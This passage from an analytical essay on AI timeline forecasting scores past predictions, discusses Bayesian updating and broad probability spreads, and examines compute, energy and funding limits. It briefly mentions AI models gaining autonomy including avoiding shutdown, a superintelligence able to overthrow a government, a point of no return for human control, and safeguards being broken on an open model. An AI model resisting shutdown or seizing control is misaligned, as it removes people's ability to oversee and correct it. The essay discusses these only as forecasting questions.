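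The scenario's decent grades so far therefore do little to support the model, because many models would have predicted similar progress over the first year. The model gave a median of December 2028 for superhuman coders, but Lifland had already moved his own median to 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he wrote that 2030 now looked like the better estimate.

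### Amodei's prediction about code

In March 2025 Amodei said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. The six months ended in September 2025, and the 90% prediction was wrong if he meant code in general. In April 2025 Google's chief executive had said that well over 30% of the company's new code involved AI suggestions, and many employers were far behind Google. In October Amodei said the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with.

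Amodei's prediction came with no rule for judging whether it had come true, so both sides can claim to have been right. A grader would need to know whose code counted and whether a line still counted as the AI's after a programmer rewrote it. On the broad reading, Amodei was right about the direction of change but expected it too soon, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. But Google's figures on human involvement show that the share of code written by AI was a poor guide to how much people still mattered.

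Another of Anthropic's predictions is about to come due. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the company's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 testable, and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. The post credits Anthropic with making a prediction at all but expresses a wish for more precision and intermediate steps. The 6% estimate will have an excellent Brier score of 0.004 if powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, and a terrible one of 0.88 if it does. Anthropic's own forecast can't be scored this way unless the company gives a probability.

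### Superforecasters, experts and enthusiasts

Track records of many people answering fixed questions are more informative than a few memorable predictions. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have answers so far.

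Both groups badly underestimated AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and the specialists 24.6%. If the four results were independent, they would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. The results weren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores together, but the specialists were still clearly less wrong.

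On climate technology, the forecasters expected too much progress rather than too little. The specialists expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists also made the larger error about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Different specialists answered the climate and AI questions, but in both fields they expected faster change than the superforecasters did. This made the specialists more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen, which explains how the groups could end with nearly identical accuracy overall. It also suggests that some of the AI specialists' advantage came from general optimism about technology rather than special insight.

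The individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did no better than extending the trend.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people. Most were junior, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Such a group might seem likely to overestimate progress.

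| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

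The median forecast was close on most benchmarks, but it was half the actual figure for revenue and more than three times the actual level of public concern. The survey gave an outdated revenue baseline, which explains some of the revenue error but not most of it. Respondents who expected machines to outdo workers by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. A person can therefore predict next year's test scores well and still be decades wrong about AGI, because the AGI forecast depends on what those scores mean for progress toward it.

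Some forecasts were nearly reached before the survey that collected them had closed. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon measured by the end of the year would be 3.4 hours, and superforecasters predicted 3.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May.

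### How the expected dates moved

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved much closer since 2020. On Metaculus, the average forecast fell from about 50 years away to about five in the four years to early 2025. Researchers also shortened their forecasts, though they remained far more cautious. AI Impacts, a research group, asked people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022, their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2060. A year later, that date had moved up to 2047.

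The wording of the question affected the answer more than the year between surveys did. In the 2023 survey, the answer to the question about tasks was 2047. The answer to nearly the same question, when every occupation would be fully automatable, was 2116, which is 69 years later. The 2022 answer to the occupations question was 2164, a difference of 48 years from the 2023 answer.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out in 2025 that the meaning of "long" timelines had also changed. People with "long" timelines now often expected human-level AI in ten or twenty years, which would once have sounded startlingly soon. Someone who hears that experts disagree about whether timelines are short or long may not realise that both camps now expect AGI within a few decades.

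Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. These are their median dates for AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, though the older entries often use looser definitions.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
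| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The postponements during 2025 had several causes, including slower progress than *AI 2027* projected and corrections to the model. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier because coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo's estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double had fallen from 5.5 months to 4. Their dates moved slightly earlier again in August, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and sharply earlier in November, in the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

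In November 2020, Kokotajlo gave roughly a 50% chance that the point of no return would come by 2030. The group's list of his past views uses this as his median for AGI, but by his own definition that point could come years before AGI. The deadline is four years away, and even then nobody may be able to tell whether he was right.

### Can a good forecaster see the next revision coming?

A consistent forecaster should not expect their next revision to be upward or downward on average, so someone who expects to be more worried next year already has reason to be. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to AGI by 2030 but thinks next month's news is equally likely to raise that estimate to 60% or lower it to 30%. Those two figures average 45%, so the estimate should already be 45%.

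The rule applies to the average revision, so frequent small movements one way can balance a rare large one the other way. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. The chance that it arrives within five years is then 41%. After a year without AGI, the chance that it arrives by the same deadline drops to 34%. The forecaster could have predicted that this drop was 90% likely, but the 10% chance of AGI arriving that year, which would raise the forecast to 100%, balances it exactly.

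A forecaster's median date can also move later without any inconsistency. In the same example, the median is always about 6.6 years away, so it moves a year later with every year that passes without AGI. Someone who keeps saying "six or seven years" isn't necessarily making excuses. Critics should instead check the probability that person gives to a fixed deadline.

The long fall in the Metaculus forecast looks harder to justify. When a forecast moves mostly in one direction for years, forecasters have probably reacted too slowly to each piece of news. The fall could also reflect a run of surprises with a common cause, such as the unexpected success of large language models, and the people forecasting on the site changed over that time. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast later and then earlier, which looks more like what a consistent forecaster would do, although a handful of revisions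 can't establish that.

### Did past warnings cry wolf?

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce fake news. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Episodes like this support the argument that past false alarms discredit present warnings. Lambert's point about the risks debated in 2023 and 2024 was one version of this argument, and Newport made another around the end of 2025. AI leaders had predicted that agents would transform working life that year, but the agents disappointed, so Newport proposed paying less attention to what AI might eventually do and more to what it was already doing.

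Newport was right about most agents in 2025, but the delay was short. Kokotajlo reports that annualised revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed $2.5 billion by early February 2026, nine months after its release. It would therefore have been a mistake to conclude from 2025 that predictions about agents were worthless.

Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives the fullest reply to the general argument. In his example, a doctor warns a patient that 100 milligrams of an experimental drug may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The doctor had claimed only that some dose would eventually kill and that nobody knew which.

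The reply depends on how confident the warnings were. In another of Alexander's examples, one theory gives a 2% chance that Vladimir Putin will use a tactical nuclear weapon each time the West sends Ukraine a new kind of arms, and a rival theory gives no chance. Someone who sees three deliveries pass without a nuclear strike should lower their belief in the 2% theory only from 50% to 48.5%. If that theory had given a 90% chance each time, their belief in it should have fallen to about 0.1%.

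Alexander also admits that the reply can excuse too much. He invents a character called Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. Each time they win and democracy survives, listeners should believe her less. Her warning differs from the drug example because a drug must become toxic at some dose, so the danger rises with each increase, whereas nothing requires a party to overthrow democracy eventually.

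The reply works better for some AI warnings than for others. Alexander thinks it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists by 2500, and he is surely right. Warnings about such abilities are like the doctor's, and a few premature ones do little to discredit the next. But permanent loss of control also depends on alignment, security and whether people respond, all of which could improve, so it isn't bound to happen once AI reaches some level of ability. Someone who gives high odds every year that the last chance to act is about to pass is more like Penny Panic than the doctor.

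Failed predictions can also be hard to find. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked for a link to a prediction about AI danger that had been falsified, having seen only bare assertions or posts that turned out to be consistent with the present world. Many warnings gave no date, so they can't be counted as either failures or successes.

A long run of safety is weak reassurance when there is a specific reason to expect a change. Bet On It's *So Far* (2016) illustrates this with the calendar. Every year for centuries had been numbered below 2017, but that was no reason to doubt that 2017 would come next. The analogy fits AI less well, because informed people disagree about how advanced AI will behave, while everyone agrees on how calendars work.

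### From predicting capability to predicting lost control

A person's accurate forecasts of AI capabilities give some reason to trust their next capability forecast, but much weaker reason to trust their views on controlling AI. The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

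We may never accumulate direct evidence about the worst outcomes. Every prediction of human extinction has failed so far, but anyone alive to check would find this even if the risk had been high. People would survive smaller losses of control, such as a botnet that nobody can remove, and could check whether predictions of them came true.

In these records, forecasters also did poorly at predicting how people and governments would react, which last-chance claims depend on. They expected propaganda to spread, China to form a national project and public concern to rise, but the first two didn't happen and concern hardly rose. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and finds that the essay's clearest miss was expecting open-source models to fade. If forecasters predict technology better than they predict societies, a person's date for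 the end of human influence deserves less confidence than the same person's date for AGI.

The closest thing to a scored record of predictions about AI danger is the 2025 survey, which asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models in several areas that year. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, which includes the ability to avoid being shut down, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, and the largest error was the 30% forecast, which underestimated the danger. Three questions are far too few to establish a bias, and they cover what the models could do rather than whether anyone would lose control of them.

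## How much confidence about dates does the evidence allow?

In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay, Toby Ord argues that whether AI timelines are short or long is the wrong question. He says the evidence cannot settle it, and that a sensible forecast spreads its probability from the next few years into the next century.

Ord's forecast concerns transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He compares forecasters to hikers who see a cloud high on a mountain. The hikers can sensibly pack ropes for the climb through it, even though they won't be able to say exactly when they entered it. This is a fair defence of planning around a vague term, but the vagueness also limits how precise a forecast can be. If observers could reasonably disagree by two years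 about when transformative AI arrived, nobody should claim to forecast its arrival to within one year.

### The case for a broad spread

Ord's main argument is that smart, informed people have kept disagreeing. Someone who puts nearly all their probability on a few years has to believe that equally well-informed people who disagree are almost certainly wrong. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance to 2027–2030 and 5% to 2038–2045, while another reverses those figures. A listener who trusts them equally should give each period 42.5%, and so can't share either forecaster's confidence.

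A forecaster with a better record or access to internal data deserves more weight, and some disagreements last only because people ignore evidence. But unequal trust narrows the spread less than one might expect. A listener who trusts the first forecaster four times as much as the second should still give 2027–2030 a probability of only 65%.

Many forecasters are also unsure, including some known for short timelines. At the time of the essay, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord thinks "no idea when it will happen" summarises this better than "4 years". He divides the forecast by US presidential term, and the share for each term implies a yearly chance of such AI arriving if it hasn't already.

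| Presidential term | Kokotajlo's probability | Implied hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 11% |
| Next, to January 2033 | 35% | 15% |
| Following, to January 2037 | 13% | 10% |
| Later | 24% | Not defined |

The hazard rate rises and then falls. The fall makes sense for someone who is unsure how hard the problem is. If AI hasn't reached this level by 2033, the problem is probably harder than it looked in 2026, so the chance of reaching it in each later year should be lower.

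Ord's own forecast is broader still, with a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. Someone with this forecast can truthfully say both that AI might transform the world within five years and that it will probably take longer. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement about timelines comes from people emphasising different parts of similar forecasts.

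### Forecasts from November 2026

Eight months later, several forecasters made their predictions much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. By their definition, a company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

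Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says he changed his mind largely because of progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in autumn 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, in which persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields turn up many results that people missed. Ord has objected that AI shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel answers that AI companies want methods that work and care little about new theory.

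That answer is good for theory but weaker for research that needs a lot of computing power. A computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, whereas a company may need a large share of its chips to find out whether a training method works at full scale. Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, raised a related doubt in the debate with Kokotajlo that Patel hosted. Erdil traced their disagreement to the software-only singularity, a scenario in which AI keeps making research more efficient with a roughly fixed stock of chips and data. This feedback would continue through many orders of magnitude, and ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil considers the evidence for this scenario insufficient.

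The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose views Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, made the most urgent forecast. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the autumn's revisions but worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

| Forecaster | What would arrive | When |
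|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano, in Mowshowitz | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
| Sentinel, in Croxton | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
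| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Erdil, in Patel | Software-only singularity | 10–20% within three years |
| Erdil, in Patel | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Averaging these rows would be misleading, because an AI that can replace AI researchers might come years before one that can replace everybody else. The forecasts from Christiano and the AI Futures Project also assume that nobody substantially slows AI development. For example, if the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and a slowdown has a 25% chance of happening, the overall chance is 50%. Quoting the 60% without its condition would overstate the chance.

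None of these is a date for a point of no return. Mowshowitz considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass one in 2027. In June, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimated the gap between AGI and that point. Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He places the point of no return where people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that tried to eliminate humanity. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years, 50% under ten and 75% under fifty.

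If the length of the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, these figures imply a 6–10% chance that the point of no return comes by the end of 2030. The implied chance is probably somewhat higher, since recursive self-improvement would both bring AGI sooner and shorten the gap. A forecast of the point of no return needs a wider spread than a forecast of AGI, because the length of the gap is also uncertain.

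### Does the autumn evidence justify a narrower spread?

Lifland and colleagues changed their dates mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI has sped up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they had felt "somewhat more confident" in their forecasts. Yet even the most aggressive version of their August model put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

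A result that had such a low probability under a model can mean that the world has changed, that the model was wrong, or that the measurement is too high. Suppose a forecaster starts with the model's 4%, and sees an 80% chance that METR would report such a speed-up if it were real and a 15% chance if it weren't. The report should then raise the forecaster's probability that the speed-up is real to only 18%. A forecaster who distrusted the model and started from 25% would reach 64%. A large revision therefore makes sense mainly for someone who has lost confidence in the model. Lifland and colleagues do think their model was wrong, but they reached no strong conclusion about why, which is a reason both to move the date and to widen the spread around it.

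The group then tried several other methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, depending on how the group treated uncertainty in the inputs. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated gave late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the August model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up gave a median of February 2027. These dates are fairly close together, but the methods all rely heavily on information about one company. If METR or Anthropic's staff have overestimated the effect of AI, most of the dates will be too early.

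Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but gives several reasons in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* to suspect that they are an overestimate. METR did not rule out that much of the acceleration came from faster growth in the computing power that Anthropic uses for experiments. In one model, doubling the usual growth rate of this computing power would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Anthropic would have good reason to buy more computing power if AI had made its researchers more productive.

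Tadepalli also doubts Anthropic staff's informal reports that AI makes them 12 times as fast. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to giving up frontier AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. But the question compared frontier AI with the older GPT-5.2, so that figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. The true speed-up probably lies between the two companies' numbers, which are far apart.

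Other evidence weakens the case for a narrow forecast. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from about 2 to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind has caught up in public models even though its internal models were presumably weaker, which is surprising if AI assistance now decides who leads. Even if we knew that AI would soon automate AI research, we still wouldn't know whether it could then get the data it needs to master other fields.

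The autumn evidence should still move a broad forecast. A reader might begin with Ord's one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. If METR's finding is 2.5 times as likely if that is true as if it isn't, the chance rises to about 38%, and the median moves from 2038 to about 2034. The forecast becomes earlier but not much narrower, since the chance that transformative AI takes more than a century falls only from 10% to about 8%.

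Recent revisions also support a wide range of dates. Between January and April, Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. If one quarter's news can shift a median by about 18 months, forecasters should hesitate to put most of the probability on a single year.

### Do forecasters who read one another count separately?

Several people reached similar conclusions in the same month, but they did not work independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Patel cites METR's assessment and thanks Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project for help with the essay. Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's timelines. Cotra, who works at METR, thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on the analysis of METR's findings. Sharing drafts catches mistakes, but when forecasters rely on each other, one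 mistake can affect everyone's date.

Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), their average is worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Five forecasters with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.3 independent ones. A hundred are worth about 1.4. The correlation here is invented, but if it is anywhere near that high, finding another forecaster who has read the METR report adds very little.

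The timing of the revisions may also mislead. Mowshowitz thinks many people were correcting an earlier failure to take Anthropic's and OpenAI's own statements seriously. If so, the revisions cluster in November because people started paying attention then, and much of the evidence behind them is older.

Sceptics share sources too. Tadepalli relies on a model by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who also helped Cotra with modelling, yet Tadepalli and Cotra reached different conclusions. Disagreement despite so much shared reading is more informative than agreement that results from it, which supports Ord's argument. Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed the same evidence face to face and still gave chances of over 50% and about 20% for an intelligence explosion before 2029. Giving their estimates equal weight yields a chance of at least 35%, which doesn't justify either a confident prediction or a dismissal.

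### What a quiet year should change

Ord expects people to ridicule the forecasters behind AI 2027 if that year passes without incident. One missed date is weak evidence against a forecast that spreads its probability over many years, but the evidence grows stronger with each uneventful year.

Suppose someone gives equal weight to two hypotheses about a visible milestone, such as an AI company replacing its human researchers. If the milestone hasn't yet arrived, its chance of arriving in the next year is 40% under the near hypothesis and 3% under the far one. Out of 100 cases, split evenly between the hypotheses, the milestone doesn't arrive in the first year in 30 near cases and 48.5 far ones. After a year without the milestone, the probability of the near hypothesis therefore falls from 50% to 30 out of 78.5, or about 38%.

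| Quiet years so far | Probability of the near hypothesis | Chance that the milestone arrives next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 22% |
| 1 | 38% | 17% |
| 2 | 28% | 13% |
| 3 | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 8% | 6% |

Someone who believes the near hypothesis should become less confident after one quiet year and come close to abandoning it after five. If they still give it equal weight after five, they need to point to new evidence in its favour.

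Years without the event lower this person's estimate for next year only because the person doesn't know the hazard rate. Someone certain that the rate is a constant 10% should expect a 10% chance next year however many years have passed without the event, just as a run without sixes doesn't change the chance of a six on a die known to be fair. Someone who thinks the event is less likely next year because it hasn't happened yet must therefore think the true rate might be low, while someone who thinks it is overdue must think the rate is rising.

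The yearly chance of passing a point of no return may well be rising, since AI keeps improving. Suppose the hypothesis that the point is near implies chances of 5%, 15% and 40% in successive years. One year without the event then lowers the probability of that hypothesis only from 50% to 49%, and three such years lower it to 35%. A forecaster whose predicted year has passed without the event can legitimately cite a rising chance in their defence, but only if they published the yearly figures beforehand. Otherwise they can keep moving the high-probability years into the future.

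A year can also pass without the milestone but with clear signs that it is approaching. If a sign three times as likely under the near hypothesis appeared during the first quiet year, that hypothesis's probability would end the year at 65%, higher than it began. The absence of an expected sign can lower that probability. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought METR's time horizon to eight hours by August. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, but the large jump didn't happen, and Greenblatt counted its absence as evidence. Looking for missing steps like this during a quiet year is more useful than waiting for the milestone itself.

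The calculation works only for milestones people can see. Years without a visible milestone provide almost no evidence about a point of no return that people could pass without noticing.

### What would justify confidence in a date

Someone who gives a 30% chance that the point of no return is within three years would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 21 to reach 90%, meaning evidence 21 times as likely if the point is that near as if it is further off. They would need equally strong evidence in the other direction to fall to 2%. The measurements of AI systems, research and incidents give a combined ratio of only about 1.4 in favour of the point being within three years, or 2.7 on a more trusting reading of METR's redacted evidence. A person can start from a much higher or lower figure than 30%, but most of their confidence then comes from that starting point, which they need to justify.

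Amodei has made one of the most confident near-term predictions. According to Forethought, he wrote in February 2025 that AI would almost certainly amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2030. If "almost certainly" means 95% and he still holds that view, the chance of this happening in a given year, if it hasn't already, must average about 53% over the remaining four years. To justify this, he would need to know what level of ability is enough, for example because AI had already replaced the researchers at some laboratory. He would also need a forecasting method that had correctly dated several earlier steps at more than one company, and whose predicted date changed little when other people varied its assumptions.

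Confident denials should meet the same standard. If Marcus is 99% sure that no singularity will come this decade, he puts the chance at an average of about 0.25% a year. To justify that, he would need to identify something essential to AI and show that AI has made no progress on it while improving at everything else. Poor judgment about research is a plausible candidate, but a few disappointing tests in 2026 can't show that the weakness will last until 2031. Sceptics also have to explain why so many cautious forecasts proved too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that few people other than the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic over the past 18 months, and those leaders only slightly.

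Some evidence will arrive soon. At the end of their debate, Kokotajlo predicted superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil predicted AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots doing simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Success at these tasks would fit both forecasts and so do little to settle the argument. Failure at all of them would be strong evidence against Kokotajlo's date and suggest that even Erdil was too optimistic. Interpreting mixed results will require good tests, but Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Forecasters may therefore be nearly as unsure a year before superintelligence as they are now.

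## Is there a business-as-usual forecast to fall back on?

Someone who distrusts every dated forecast of advanced AI may decide to assume that the next few years will be like the last few. That is a forecast too, and it can mean three different things:

- Standstill: AI stays about as capable as it is now.
- Steady progress: AI keeps improving at its recent rate.
- Ordinary change: the economy and society keep changing at their recent rate.

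Steady AI progress makes a forecast of ordinary change harder to believe. If METR's doubling times held for two more years, today's extrapolated time horizon of 35 to 60 hours would reach about 460 hours at the slower rate and 2,900 at the faster one. That is between three months and almost a year and a half of full-time work. AI that could complete half of the well-specified software projects of that length might still change little for most people, since real work is messier than METR's tasks. But a forecaster who expects both steady progress and ordinary change has to explain why such a large improvement would have little effect.

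The conflict would disappear if AI abruptly stopped improving, but none of the main measures of AI ability has levelled off.

### Does every path contain a break?

Some people conclude that no business-as-usual forecast is credible. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Over the next several years, the inputs to AI (chips, power, money and research) will either keep growing at about their recent pace or stop doing so.
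2. If they keep growing, AI will soon have abilities with large effects on work, security or politics.
3. If they stop, the investment boom ends, and the end of such a large boom is itself a break.
4. So a break is coming either way.

In *The future of AI* (2025), a set of five scenarios, the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) writes that "there is no business-as-usual scenario". CFG argues that even today's AI can change work and cultural institutions once enough people adopt it. In its calmest scenario, Plateau, high-quality training data run short and funding dries up. The leading company then tries one last enormous training run, which brings only modest gains, and AI shares crash.

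That version of Plateau then becomes surprisingly pleasant. Doctors learn to check AI's advice, tens of millions of people use cheap assistants, and by 2029 AI is one more tool. Investors experience the break, but a nurse who lived through those years would probably call them business as usual, so CFG's own story fits poorly with its slogan. In the other version, the training run succeeds, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a similar model that anyone can download, and hackers exploit the uncensored copies. Plateau's timetable has already failed, though, because CFG had funding and progress drying up by late 2026 and neither has.

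*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), includes a calm scenario called Slow Burn, in which AI progress slows, few organisations adopt AI widely, and security measures contain most of the harm. However, GO-Science supports the second premise. On its middle trajectory, where progress merely continues, AI in 2030 matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. That trajectory has two scenarios, an economic boom in which people keep their place in most work and another in which AI pushes them out of it. Misaligned systems become a severe danger only in the fifth scenario, Take-Off.

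These lists don't show how likely each scenario is. GO-Science declines to give probabilities, and one calm scenario out of five doesn't mean a 20% chance of calm. For the 2023 edition, whose method the new one follows, GO-Science began with 32 combinations of extreme outcomes, cut them to 13 by removing incoherent ones, and had experts vote for the five most diverse and informative. CFG also chose its scenarios partly to provoke thought. People who select for variety tend to pass over calm futures, even likely ones, so the shortage of calm scenarios in such reports is only weak evidence that the future won't be calm.

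In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, made an older argument of this kind about economic growth in general. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Growth at today's rate must therefore be a phase that will end in stagnation, explosive growth or collapse.

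This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks of 2% growth as the world's natural state, but it is almost no help in predicting when this phase of growth will end. If the phase were equally likely to end in any of those 8,200 years, the chance of it ending in the next ten would be about 0.1%. Karnofsky expects an early end for separate reasons, which concern AI.

### How long can the inputs keep growing?

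The same arithmetic is much more pressing for AI, because its inputs grow much faster than 2%. Josh You estimates for Epoch AI, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the total computing power available has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The higher figure includes the surge of 2023. Since the total can't outgrow sales for long, 2.5 is the better guide to the next few years.

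Four more years at that pace would multiply AI computing power by 39. If each year's new chips do 40% more computing for the same electricity, the world would need about ten times as many AI chips as it has now, and about ten times as much electricity to run them.

All data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). If we assume AI accounts for 100 of those today, it would need about 1,000 by late 2030, the output of more than a hundred large nuclear reactors running continuously. The International Energy Agency expects all the world's data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). The agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging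 and power equipment to limit growth. Unless chip efficiency improves faster than in this example, the forecast implies that growth in AI computing will slow.

Money sets a tighter limit. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling each year, it would rise from an annual rate of $40 billion to $640 billion in late 2028 and $10 trillion in late 2030, about a third of current US output. Investors might conceivably fund $640 billion a year, but they could fund $10 trillion only if AI had already made the economy vastly larger.

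For now, the limit seems to be supply rather than demand. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the units of text that AI models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. That capacity is also growing quickly, though. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

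These limits affect how a forecast should spread probability over time. Suppose that computing power doubles every nine months until the end of 2030 and every two years after that. It would double about five times in the four years through 2030 and only twice in the next four. Anyone who thinks computing power drives AI progress should therefore consider a major advance more likely in the first period than in the second. People who expect superintelligence soon also rely on steady progress, but they need the inputs to keep growing only until it arrives.

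### What would a slowdown break?

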